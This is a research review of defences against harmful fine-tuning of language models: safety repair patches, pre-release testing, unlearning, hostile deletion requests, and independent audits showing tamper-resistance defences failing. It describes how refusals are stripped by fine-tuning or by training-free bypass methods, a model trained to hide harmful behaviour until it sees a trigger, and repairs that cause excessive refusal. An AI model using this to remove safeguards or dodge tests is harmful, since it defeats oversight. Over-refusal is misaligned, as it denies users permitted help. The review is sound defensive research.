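Li and colleagues tested the same repair under harsher conditions. They trained every weight for five passes at a learning rate of 0.00005, then gave the models requests from the StrongREJECT set. The table, which includes their own method, TRACE, shows the percentage of responses that an automatic classifier judged safe.

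| Harmful training data | Llama-3.1-8B: no repair | Llama-3.1-8B: single example | Llama-3.1-8B: TRACE | Qwen3.5-9B: no repair | Qwen3.5-9B: single example | Qwen3.5-9B: TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Alignment, 100 examples | 18 | 100 | 100 | 3 | 36 | 100 |
| PureBad, 500 examples | 10 | 67 | 100 | 5 | 53 | 100 |
| SafeRLHF, 1,000 examples | 11 | 13 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 100 |

The repair worked completely in one case out of six and had almost no effect in two. It also lowered Llama's score on database queries from 81% to 19% when the training data were harmless, though it hardly affected its scores on the other tasks. Li and colleagues benefit if a rival method looks weak, but their results are enough to reject the claim that one example works regardless of how much harmful data came before it.

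The number of harmful examples can't be the whole explanation, since Zhang and colleagues succeeded after 1,000. The repair takes about ten small steps however far the customer's training has moved the weights, so it could plausibly be too weak after heavier training. The two studies also used different harmful data and different test requests, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

### A patch prepared in advance

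Other repair methods prepare a correction before any customer arrives. RESTA, one of the simplest, trains an unsafe copy of the model and adds the difference back to each tuned model:

θ_served = θ_tuned + λ · (θ_safe − θ_unsafe)

A provider that uses one λ for all customers has to trade safety against task performance. In Li and colleagues' tests, raising λ increased the share of safe responses from a malicious customer's model from 10.5% to 74.4% but lowered an honest customer's task score from 50.4% to 6.3%.

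TRACE keeps the idea of adding a patch but trains the patch φ against a simulated customer. It repeats two steps:

1. Update the model's weights on one batch of harmful data and one of harmless tasks, with the patch switched off.
2. Freeze those weights, switch the patch on and update only the patch, using refusals and harmless tasks.

The simulated model gets steadily worse, so the patch has to work on both lightly and heavily damaged versions. With a patch trained only on the final version, 9% of responses were safe, about the same as with no patch. With the full method, at least 94% were safe in every test, including those with mixed data, and task scores stayed within 1.7 points of the unrepaired model's. Preparing the patch took 21 minutes, and adding it to a customer's model took 0.4 seconds.

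Li and colleagues tested two models, of eight and nine billion parameters, and left for future work attacks designed to defeat the patch. Their classifier also seems to have overstated the damage before repair. It classified at most 10% of responses as safe after training on PureBad, but the StrongREJECT rubric counted 58% of them as refusals.

### Repairs that refuse too much

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score in these tests. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes a repair that adds the refusal direction back into a damaged model's activations. One version brought a Qwen model to 98% refusals of harmful requests, compared with 99% originally. This looks like a complete repair if you test only harmful requests. The best version for a Llama model reached 37%, compared with 92% originally.

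Zhang and colleagues measured usefulness with database queries, mathematics, summaries, general knowledge and conversation. These tests would detect a model that refuses everything but could miss one that refuses harmless questions about topics such as household poisons. A variant of their method adds the safety gradient directly, and the model began to reject many harmless requests once the added amount was about 20% above the standard setting. TRACE pairs every harmful request with the same refusal sentence, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to restore the original model's judgement in borderline cases.

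Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, note that papers on repair rarely report misuse, over-refusal and general ability together. They report all three for their own patch, which they added to eight publicly available relatives of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Before the patch, these models scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's safety-trained version. The patch raised their safety by 8.5 points, with little change in over-refusal or general ability. On Qwen models, the gains in safety came with larger losses on other measures.

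### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

The provider can test every tuned model and refuse to serve those that fail. It sends the model a set of harmful requests and blocks it if the share of harmful answers exceeds a threshold. Small tests can miss rare failures. For example, a model that answers 1% of harmful requests has a 37% chance of answering none in a test of 100.

Even a larger test will badly underestimate the danger if the model behaves well until it sees a trigger that the test doesn't include. After Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to behave this way, it answered 12.4% of harmful requests without the trigger and 92.7% with it.

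Monitoring gives the provider another chance to catch such a model. OpenAI's customers use their tuned models through the company's API, so every request and answer passes through OpenAI's servers. A provider in that position can filter the answers, look for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests and withdraw the model. If someone needs 90 attempts to get one harmful answer, the provider can see all of them.

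### What providers say they do

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a post-training test covering 13 categories, including violence, hate, self-harm and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold, but the thresholds are not in the guide. OpenAI blocks a model that fails too often in any category and tells the customer which categories were responsible. None of the 13 deals specifically with biological weapons or cyberattacks, though the illicit category could cover both.

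Zhang and colleagues were able to train GPT-4.1 on 100 harmful examples and then query the tuned model, which answered almost every harmful request. Their results raise doubts about how well OpenAI's checks worked at the time, though OpenAI may have tightened them since.

OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Tuned models will stay available until OpenAI retires their base models, so they will still need monitoring after the training service closes.

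In documentation from around March 2025, Microsoft said that it screens training data and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. It then tests the tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. A customer can also pause a job, but can use the partly trained model only after Microsoft has evaluated its safety.

Microsoft says it uses LoRA for fine-tuning, so its customers can't carry out the full-parameter attacks in Li and colleagues' tests. The single-example repair might work better on Microsoft's service than it did in those tests.

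### Why downloaded weights get no protection

Every defence in this section depends on the provider to carry it out. An attacker who has downloaded the weights fully controls any further training, as *A Few Steps Further* (2026) sets out, and can skip all of these defences. Li and colleagues assume that the provider releases neither the tuned weights nor the patch.

Repairing a model before releasing its weights would not solve the problem, because an attacker can train the repaired model again.

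Repair can still help people who download a model and want it to be safe. Han and Takahashi designed their patch for organisations that use other people's tuned models and can't repeat the original safety training. Such an organisation has no reason to remove the patch. A developer who wants to keep control over people who do have a reason to remove it has to withhold the weights, at least for a time, as in a staged release.

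## Forgetting guaranteed by proof, and hostile deletion requests

A provider that keeps its weights private may still have to change them when someone exercises a legal right to erasure. That person cannot easily check the result, because tests of a model's answers can miss knowledge that a little more training brings back. Some researchers therefore want a mathematical proof of forgetting. Such a proof suits personal data better than dangerous knowledge, because the personal records to delete are known. But it relies on assumptions about how people choose their requests, and a hostile requester can violate those assumptions.

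### Retraining in shards

Exact unlearning gives the model the same probability distribution as one retrained without the deleted data. The simplest method is to retrain from scratch. SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in *Machine Unlearning* (2019), reduces the computation this takes. The developer splits the data into k separate shards and trains one model on each, and the models don't exchange updates. The system combines the answers of all k models, for example by majority vote. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Each model also receives its shard in slices, and the developer saves the weights before adding each slice, so retraining can start from the last save before the deleted record was added.

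The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If m requests fall at random among k shards, the share of models to retrain is on average

1 − (1 − 1/k)^m.

With ten shards, one request affects 10% of the models and 20 requests affect about 88%. Using more shards reduces the retraining needed for a single request but leaves each model with less data to learn from. In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025) used three shards on three image datasets, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. When they deleted up to 30% of the images at random, the accuracy of a fully retrained model hardly changed, while SISA's declined steadily.

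Those were small image classifiers. If a provider split a large language model's training text into ten shards, each of the ten resulting models would learn from a tenth of the text, and the provider would have to run all ten for every answer.

### The certified condition

Certified unlearning asks for a model that is statistically close to a retrained one, which can take much less computation. Let A be the training procedure, D the full data, D_u the records to delete and D_r the rest. U is the unlearning procedure, which may also use stored statistics S about the data. In the definition by Sekhari and colleagues that *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) uses, unlearning is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set T of possible models,

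Pr[U(D_u, A(D), S(D)) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(∅, A(D_r), S(D_r)) ∈ T] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The left side describes a model that learned the records and then unlearned them. On the right is a model that never had them and went through the unlearning procedure with nothing to delete.

When ε and δ are small, no test can reliably tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. A certificate therefore means little unless its ε is known. Suppose 10% of retrained models would reveal a certain address. With ε = 0.1, at most about 11% of unlearned models would reveal it, plus δ, which is normally tiny. With ε = 5, the factor e^ε is about 148, and the condition allows more than 99% of unlearned models to reveal the address.

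Many certified methods first bound how far the unlearned weights can be from the retrained ones, then add random noise to hide the difference. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the standard formula for Gaussian noise gives a standard deviation of about 9.7 times that bound. The bound is easiest to prove for convex models, whose loss has a single valley, so training ends near the same point wherever it starts. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2021) gives algorithms for convex models that handle an arbitrarily long sequence of hostile updates without growing slower or less accurate.

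The training losses of neural networks are not convex, and most practical unlearning methods for language models come with no proof of forgetting. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that methods using only gradients from the forgotten data could ever have one. It analyzes two linear models trained on the same datasets in different orders. Under gradient ascent, the difference between their weights grows at every step along the directions that the forgotten data occupy, so their predictions diverge exponentially and at most one of them can stay close to a given retrained model.

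In the linear case, the method still fails even if each model is given its own target to account for the effect of training order on a retrained model. The distance between two fixed targets doesn't change, while the unlearned models keep moving apart.

Yu and colleagues saw a similar effect in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then used the same method to unlearn the safety data. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the safety data had come first and by 2.9 when they had come last. This result does not rule out certified methods, which typically have additional requirements, such as access to the retained data or changes to the original training.

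### Requests chosen after seeing the model

Many proofs assume that the list of deletions does not depend on the provider's random choices, but this assumption can fail. Suppose a provider tosses a coin to assign each record to one of two shards, then publishes a model for each shard that reveals which records it was trained on. If the requesters chose their deletions before the coin tosses, the remaining records are still spread at random, as they would be after training from scratch.

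Now suppose the requesters look at the models first and ask the provider to delete everything in shard 2. If ten records survive, all of them are in shard 1. Fresh training on the same ten would put them all there with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. With T as the set of outcomes in which shard 2 is empty, the certified condition requires

1 ≤ e^ε / 1024 + δ.

At ε = 1, the first term on the right is about 0.003, so δ would have to be at least 0.997, which gives no useful guarantee. The provider retrained correctly after every request, but the requests carried information about the old coin tosses into the new model.

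In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), Gupta and colleagues proposed a repair based on differential privacy, which limits how much any single input can affect what a system publishes. Here the protected inputs are the coin tosses. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) explains that if an algorithm keeps its internal randomness private in this sense, and has a guarantee for requests fixed in advance, it also has one for requests chosen later. In the example, the provider could hide the two models and publish only their combined answers with some noise, so that requesters would learn very little about who is in which shard. The noise makes the answers less accurate, and since each answer still reveals a little, the provider has to add more noise or answer fewer questions.

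Deleted records can still be exposed when the coin tosses are hidden. Chourasia and Shah prove in *Forget Unlearning* that an algorithm can meet the stricter, adaptive definition and still expose deleted records completely. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, illustrate the problem with a public noticeboard. A requester has Alice's message deleted, then has Bob's deleted if Alice's mentioned Bob, or Charlie's if it didn't. Anyone who knows this rule can later tell whether Alice mentioned Bob by checking whether Bob's or Charlie's message is missing.

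Chourasia and Shah would prevent this by applying differential privacy to the records, so that no release reveals much about any one person. Cohen and colleagues object that Chourasia and Shah's definition is too strict, because it rules out even a noticeboard or an exact sum.

### Harm to people who did not ask for deletion

Perfect retraining can also expose people who keep their data in the system. Suppose five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and a service publishes the median, 40. Alice, who earns 60, has her record deleted. If the service then publishes the lower of the two middle values as the new median, Alice learns that another person earns 30.

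A median reveals someone's exact value even before any deletion, so Cohen and colleagues also construct a task that a service can perform privately as long as nobody deletes anything. Under perfect retraining, an attacker who controls a very small share of the records can reconstruct almost all the other records by deleting their own one at a time. In a simpler version of the attack, which needs more records, the service reports how many values have a count that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The attacker holds a multiple of three copies of each value and deletes two copies of one of them, leaving a remainder of 1. The service then includes that value in its total only if someone else also holds it.

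These tasks are artificial, and nobody has shown an equivalent attack on a language model. They still undermine the idea that matching a retrained model is enough for privacy. Cohen and colleagues instead propose requiring that deletions reveal nothing about the remaining people beyond what the first release and the deleted values already reveal.

### Hostile requests to image classifiers

Someone who requests deletion may only want to damage the model. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies a data owner who asks the provider to forget images that were never in the training set but look almost identical to images that were. This attacker has some of the training data, knows the unlearning method, and either knows the model's weights (full access) or sees only its loss on images the attacker chooses (query access).

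They attacked two image classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and one on the much larger ImageNet. The provider unlearned by gradient ascent, taking only one step because a request held at most 100 images and a batch held 128. The table shows the average accuracy lost on retained training images, in percentage points, compared with an honest request of the same size.

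| Images in the request | CIFAR-10, full access | CIFAR-10, query access | ImageNet, full access | ImageNet, query access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 69.0 |
| 20 | 93.2 | 27.0 | 79.6 | 59.5 |
| 50 | 91.9 | 15.6 | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 11.9 | 96.7 | 26.4 |

Accuracy on new test images fell to 3.6% for CIFAR-10 and 0.4% for ImageNet in the worst cases with full access. For query access to the CIFAR-10 model, the abstract gives 8.5%, but the detailed results show a largest loss of 38 points, which would leave the model right about half the time. Adding a term to protect the retained images did not help, as the largest losses with full access were around 90 points or more. Huang and colleagues could also confine most of the damage to one class of images.

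The attacker does not need to know exactly which unlearning method the provider uses. When the researchers designed requests of 20 images for one variant of gradient ascent and the provider used another, the largest losses still exceeded 90 points. Requests prepared on a different CIFAR-10 model did less damage. The target lost 48 points on average with ten images but only 4 with 100.

*A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) identified a similar attack earlier, called over-unlearning. A user who did contribute training data submits altered versions of it that carry more information than the originals, so the model forgets more than it should. The cloud company hosting the model doesn't hold the training data, so it cannot retrain or compare the submission with the original, and must use approximate methods that need only the submitted data. Hu, Wang and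 colleagues report that both of their ways of altering images could seriously reduce the model's usefulness, even though the user could only query it.

### Hostile requests to language models

Language models are vulnerable to related attacks, though the evidence is newer and the damage is usually more selective. In *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) used deletion requests with extra common words, such as "please", making up about 2% of the text. Unlearning methods tend to train a model to act ignorant whenever its input contains signs of the forgotten material, and these requests made an ordinary word one of those signs.

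The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B forget 10% of the authors in the TOFU dataset. The table gives the models' scores, from 0 to 1, on unrelated questions that contain the common word. IDK trains the model to say it does not know. Scope-aware unlearning, Ren and colleagues' defence, also trains the model to answer normal questions when forgotten material appears beside them.

| Method | Llama: honest request | Llama: hostile request | Llama: hostile, with defence | Mistral: honest request | Mistral: hostile request | Mistral: hostile, with defence |
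|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| IDK | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

The defence worked well on Llama but recovered only part of the loss on Mistral. It can also weaken the forgetting an honest requester wants. For gradient difference on Llama, the score on the questions the model was meant to forget was 0.20 with the defence and 0.01 without it.

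An attacker can damage a model by requesting the deletion of genuine, unaltered data. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, chose genuine training examples whose removal would do the most harm to 20 target questions. On Mistral-7B, removing these examples with RMU destroyed almost all the model's ability to answer the targets, while removing random examples reduced it by about 38%. They also attacked reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that judged the sentiment of film reviews, by deleting 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data. Some answers became wrong while the written reasoning still appeared to support them, which makes the error harder to notice. Altered examples worked better than genuine ones. In one test that deleted 5% of the data, they succeeded three times as often as randomly altered examples.

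Honest requests can cause a milder version of the same harm. *Confess What You Know* (2026) points out that people often ask a language model to forget things it never memorised, and these requests can still produce large gradients. This happens because gradient ascent pushes down the model's score for a token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The push is 0.01 for a memorised token with p = 0.99, but 99 times as strong for a token with p = 0.01, even though there is almost nothing to forget. NPO has the same weakness at the start, because its first step equals that of gradient ascent.

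### Checking that the data were really trained on

A provider can defend against hostile deletion requests by rejecting those for data the model was not trained on. It has to accept near matches, because an exact comparison with stored training data would stop every altered image but also reject honest requests from people whose photos had been re-saved in a compressed format.

Huang and colleagues tested six ways of measuring a near match, including four kinds of image fingerprint, using compressed copies to represent honest requests. Most methods could usually distinguish crude attacks from the compressed copies. When the attacker limited the changes, many methods did worse than chance because the attacker's images were closer to the originals than the compressed copies were. A threshold strict enough to stop the attack would also have rejected many honest requests.

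A better protocol uses the submission only to look up the closest stored original, then unlearns that original. This keeps altered data out of the update, but the attacker can still choose which genuine records to delete. Among 3,000 random selections of ten CIFAR-10 images, the worst raised the error on retained images to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for a normal selection. The protocol also requires the provider to keep a searchable copy of everyone's data, which is hard to reconcile with a law meant to limit such storage.

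*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes that requesters give a language model's provider only a minimal description, such as a person's name, and let the provider work out what to forget. This stops hostile requesters from supplying the text to be forgotten, but honest requesters have to trust the provider to find the right material and not confuse two people with the same name.

Ren and colleagues tried filtering suspicious examples out of a request by removing the third on which the model had the highest loss. Llama's average score on questions with the common word was still only 0.34, compared with 0.67 for their own defence. The same filter would also leave a third of an honest requester's data unforgotten.

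### Limits on requests and tests afterwards

Limiting the number of deletion requests helps mainly against attacks that rely on volume. *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes one such attack on language models, in which a burst of requests forces so many updates that the model collapses. But ten images were enough to ruin the CIFAR-10 classifier, so a cap that stopped that attack would also block most legitimate requests. Processing requests in batches gives an attacker fewer intermediate models to compare, but it makes honest people wait while the old model stays in use, and European law normally requires a response within a month.

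The provider can also test the model after each deletion and restore the old weights if accuracy falls. This would easily catch a loss of 90 points. It would probably miss Ren and colleagues' attack, since Llama's score on questions without the common word was 0.75 after the hostile request with gradient difference and 0.70 after an honest one. A test would have to include the affected words or the 20 target questions, which the provider does not know. An honest requester whose records are the model's main source on a rare subject will also cause a real drop in accuracy and may look like an attacker. Restoring the old weights leaves that person's data in the model, so the provider still needs another way to comply, such as full retraining.

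Jasiorski and colleagues suggest repairing the damage with spare data. They held back 30% of the training images, and after each deletion they fine-tuned the model on the remaining data plus the spares most similar to the deleted images. Approximate unlearning of 25 deer pictures had cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 91.5% to 66.8%, and this repair brought it back to 91.4%. Much of the benefit came from the remaining data, since fine-tuning on it alone worked about as well in several tests. In a harder test with handwritten digits, random spares did better than similar ones, reaching 92.7% accuracy after five passes compared with 87.7%. The researchers also acknowledge that a spare closely resembling the deleted record puts some of the same information back. This could defeat the purpose of deleting a medical record, though it matters little for a picture of a deer.

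### Training again on deleted data

A certificate covers only what the original training left in the model. Suppose someone later trains both the unlearned and the retrained model with the same procedure F. The certified condition carries over:

Pr[F(unlearned) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[F(retrained) ∈ T] + δ.

This holds even if F trains on the deleted records. In the notation of the relearning test, the condition limits the average gap A_u(t) − A_r(t). For a score between 0 and 1, the gap can be at most about 0.11 when ε = 0.1. Ordinary unlearning of language models lacks this protection against leftover knowledge. But the condition does not limit A_r(t) itself, so if the retrained model can learn someone's address in a few training steps, the certified model can learn it just as quickly.

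The same thing can happen without an attacker. A developer may collect the address again from a public web page for the next version of the model. Another person's record may also have contained the address all along, in which case the retrained model would have learned it too. To keep the address out, the developer has to screen later training data for it, which requires keeping some record of what it promised to remove.

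## Whether trained-in defences hold when others attack them

Developers are usually the first to attack their own new defences, and later tests by other people have mostly been less favourable. Papers on defences report resistance to thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues at first claimed that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps, and PATCHER's developers measured lower attack success even after 2,000. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues reported that the best result from outside testers was only several hundred steps. They added that models whose defences survive repeated fine-tuning tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

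Part of the gap between the developers' claims and the outside results comes from the units. Casper and colleagues count the claims in training examples but the results in steps, each of which uses a whole batch of examples. At 32 examples a step, a defence that survives 10,000 examples has survived about 313 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues have also reduced their claim to hundreds of steps, which agrees with the outside estimate. The remaining dispute is over which attacks a defence can withstand for that long and how much ability the model loses in exchange.

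Some of the sceptics also helped develop these defences. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the TAR paper, and Frank Rudzicz, who co-wrote the RepNoise paper, both co-wrote the paper that gives the several-hundred-step estimate.

### The audits of 2024 and 2025

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), a team from Princeton and Google, audited the released TAR and RepNoise models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, posted in December 2024. They first repeated the developers' own attacks with the same code and settings. Their only change for RepNoise was to shuffle the training examples, and they ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

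TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. When the auditors ran each attack five times, the most successful run of each raised the score above 60%. The published figures lay within the range of the repeats, so they were genuine results, but each came from a single run and results varied widely between runs. If an attack succeeds in 30% of runs, a developer who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing the defence hold, while one who tries it five times has a 17% chance of seeing it hold every time.

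The auditors also looked at why TAR's results varied so much. Some attacks produced very large gradients in their first few steps, which probably moved the weights in a bad direction and damaged the model. An attack with a gentler start avoided this and consistently recovered most of the knowledge. TAR therefore seems to have protected the model largely by making the start of training unstable, which an attacker can fix.

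Neither defence had removed what it was meant to remove. Training the TAR model on text it was supposed to remember also restored much of its score on hazardous biology, and training the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples made it answer many harmful questions again. An earlier TAR model recovered without any further training, scoring about 25% on the standard exam but over 45% when the auditors put the questions in chat format and read the answer from the whole reply. A later version fixed this problem but responded badly to harmless biology questions.

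In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison, using eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and testing 11 attacks on the resulting models. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 steps. For five of the methods, the table shows the highest score after any attack that changed the weights or activations.

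| Method | WMDP-Bio, before attack | WMDP-Bio, after best attack | Conversation score, before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 71% | 7.8 out of 10 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |

A single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR was much more resistant, and only one of nine fine-tuning attacks added more than ten points, but the TAR model's text was often not fluent. Che and colleagues therefore considered its resistance unremarkable. Domenic Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, was a co-author of this study.

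### TamperBench

Each of these audits covered a few defences or a single base model. TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues published in 2026, applies the same tests to 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. Five of the models are defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each released by the developers of its defence.

The benchmark has nine attacks. Six fine-tune the model on harmful data in various forms, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one disturbs its internal activations without changing the weights. For each of the 189 pairs of model and attack, an automatic search ran 40 trials with different settings, or 7,560 in all. Hossain and colleagues took the highest StrongREJECT score among the trials that stayed within their 10% limit on lost ability.

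All 21 models had a worst score above 0.74. Among undefended models of seven or eight billion parameters, the worst scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective attack, which combined harmful data with a known way of getting past refusals, averaged 0.84 across the models. Ordinary full-parameter fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so an attacker would gain little from the more elaborate method.

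Larger models resisted attack no better than smaller ones in a preliminary test. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Hossain and colleagues used fewer trials here and only one or two attacks. None of the larger models had an added defence, so the test doesn't show how a defence would work on a larger model.

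### What TAR's lower score means

Of the five released defences, TAR lowered the worst score the most, from 0.88 to about 0.76. But even before an attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

Some of that loss comes from the exam's format, because the TAR model gave no letter in 22% of its answers. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the full replies, its score rose to 0.24, still well below the 0.40 or more that the other defended models reached.

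This makes the drop of 0.12 hard to interpret, because a weaker model can get a lower StrongREJECT score by writing worse answers. Hossain and colleagues saw the same effect in reverse among the undefended Llama models. After attack, the instruction-tuned versions refused about as often as the base versions but scored higher, apparently because their answers were better.

How well TAR appears to work also depends on the grader. Hossain and colleagues regraded the answers with a small model trained to imitate StrongREJECT scores. With this grader, TAR's average score across the malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. This is a substantial reduction, but the choice of grader does not change TAR's loss of general ability.

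A second benchmark ranks TAR last for this reason. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, attacked 11 models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. At each point they computed

(1 − accuracy on WMDP-Bio) × (average accuracy on three general tests)

and then combined the results into an average over the whole attack. TAR scored 0.145, and the undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.316. The best defended model, which used adversarial changes to activations during training, scored 0.321. With only 100 questions per test, the difference of 0.005 means nothing.

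However, the formula's first factor counts an unreadable answer as safe. It averaged 0.917 for TAR over the attack, which means the model got only about 8% of the biology questions right. Guessing would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to produce a readable answer. The second factor corrected for this, but a test that reported only the biology score would have made TAR look excellent.

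### Defences rebuilt by outsiders

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, using the settings recommended in the original papers, and applied each to three models. Four of the defences, including Booster, changed the average score after malicious attacks by at most 0.04 on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their version of TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama model and had no effect on the other two models.

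Two more defences, Targeted Vaccine and CTRL (which relies on carefully selected training data), severely degraded the Llama models without making them safe. MMLU-Pro scores fell from around 0.4 to less than 0.1, yet the average score after malicious attacks stayed at 0.70 or above.

The defences may not have caused this damage. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same mixture of data as CTRL, but without CTRL's special selection, the exam score fell just as far. The settings or the data may not have suited these models. Targeted Vaccine's developers measured usefulness only after a customer's fine-tuning, so they may never have aimed for good exam scores before it. A poor result from a rebuilt defence is therefore weaker evidence against that defence than a poor result from weights its developers released.

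### The defenders' reply

Defenders can reply that these tests are much harsher than the attacks their methods were designed to stop. Booster, for example, was designed for customers whose data contain some harmful examples, not for data that are entirely harmful. TamperBench gives some support to this reply.

Hossain and colleagues designed a weakened LoRA attack that used 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps. They searched for its most effective settings against an undefended model, tuned the defences to resist it, and searched again for the best attack on each defended model. On Qwen3-8B, tuned Booster cut the score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On Llama-3-8B, it cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR lowered the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22.

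Tuning a defence's settings usually also reduced how much it harmed the model's general performance. Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 0.14 with default settings and by 0.08 with tuned settings.

None of this helped against the full-strength attack, which reached at least 0.82 with every model and defence in this test. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to stop after 64 steps or to dilute the harmful data.

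The weakened attack is more realistic for a fine-tuning service. The provider can limit the length of a job and screen out most of the harmful examples, so the attacks that get through may look much like this one. A job of 64 steps with 16 examples each, 2% of them harmful, would include about 20 harmful examples. A defence that withstands those gives the provider some protection when its screening misses them.

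It could also help an honest developer who wants a downloaded model to keep its refusals after fine-tuning on data with a few harmful examples that nobody noticed. Qi, Wei and colleagues likewise regard protection against accidental damage as real progress, provided that the developers of a defence say clearly that this is what they offer.

### Letting the attack run longer

TamperBench varied the attacks and their settings. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues instead let a single fixed attack continue, so that a cleverer attacker could not explain any failure. They applied six defences to four models and trained each defended model with LoRA for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. They repeated this at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total, and measured harm and general ability at 21 points in each run.

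In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Even a tiny increase counts here, but the average rise in the StrongREJECT score was 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished with scores within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

Some defences were weaker than others. One defence, VAA, trains refusals to survive small weight changes and concentrates on the examples the model currently handles worst. It kept harmfulness low on Zephyr-7B at every measurement. In several other runs, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, so the attacker ended up with a less capable model.

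Most of the defences delayed the attack without stopping it. A defence that failed late in a run could therefore have passed a shorter test. None of these studies covers PATCHER, so the evidence that it resists 2,000 steps still comes from its developers' own tests.

### Attacks that need no training

A count of training steps doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who doesn't train the model. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM against two known methods that bypass refusals without fine-tuning. Across models and test sets, the methods raised attack success from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after the more effective method was applied.

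| Test requests | No defence: before | No defence: after | SEAM: before | SEAM: after | TAR: before | TAR: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% | 85% | 2% | 73% | 5% | 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% | 97% | 0% | 96% | 4% | 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% | 97% | 1% | 93% | 29% | 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection, because its self-destruction depends on the attacker following the gradient of harmful data, and these methods don't follow a gradient. TAR did better, but it answered 29% of the HarmBench requests before any attack, and it scored 47% on MMLU, compared with 68% for the undefended model. The TAR figures are uncertain, because Kuo and colleagues report 33% on HarmBench in one comparison and 77% in another for what appears to be the same search.

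They tried 96 settings of the method and counted a request as answered if any of them worked, which favours the attacker. However, ten settings chosen in advance on separate requests achieved on average 85% of the full result, so an attacker could manage with far fewer than 96.

Their partial remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), uses the same idea as TAR. It simulates the more effective of the two attacks during training and makes the attacked model less likely to give harmful answers. On a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, ART lowered that attack's success rate from 93% to 49%, but it also raised the share of harmless instructions the model refused from 0% to 11%.

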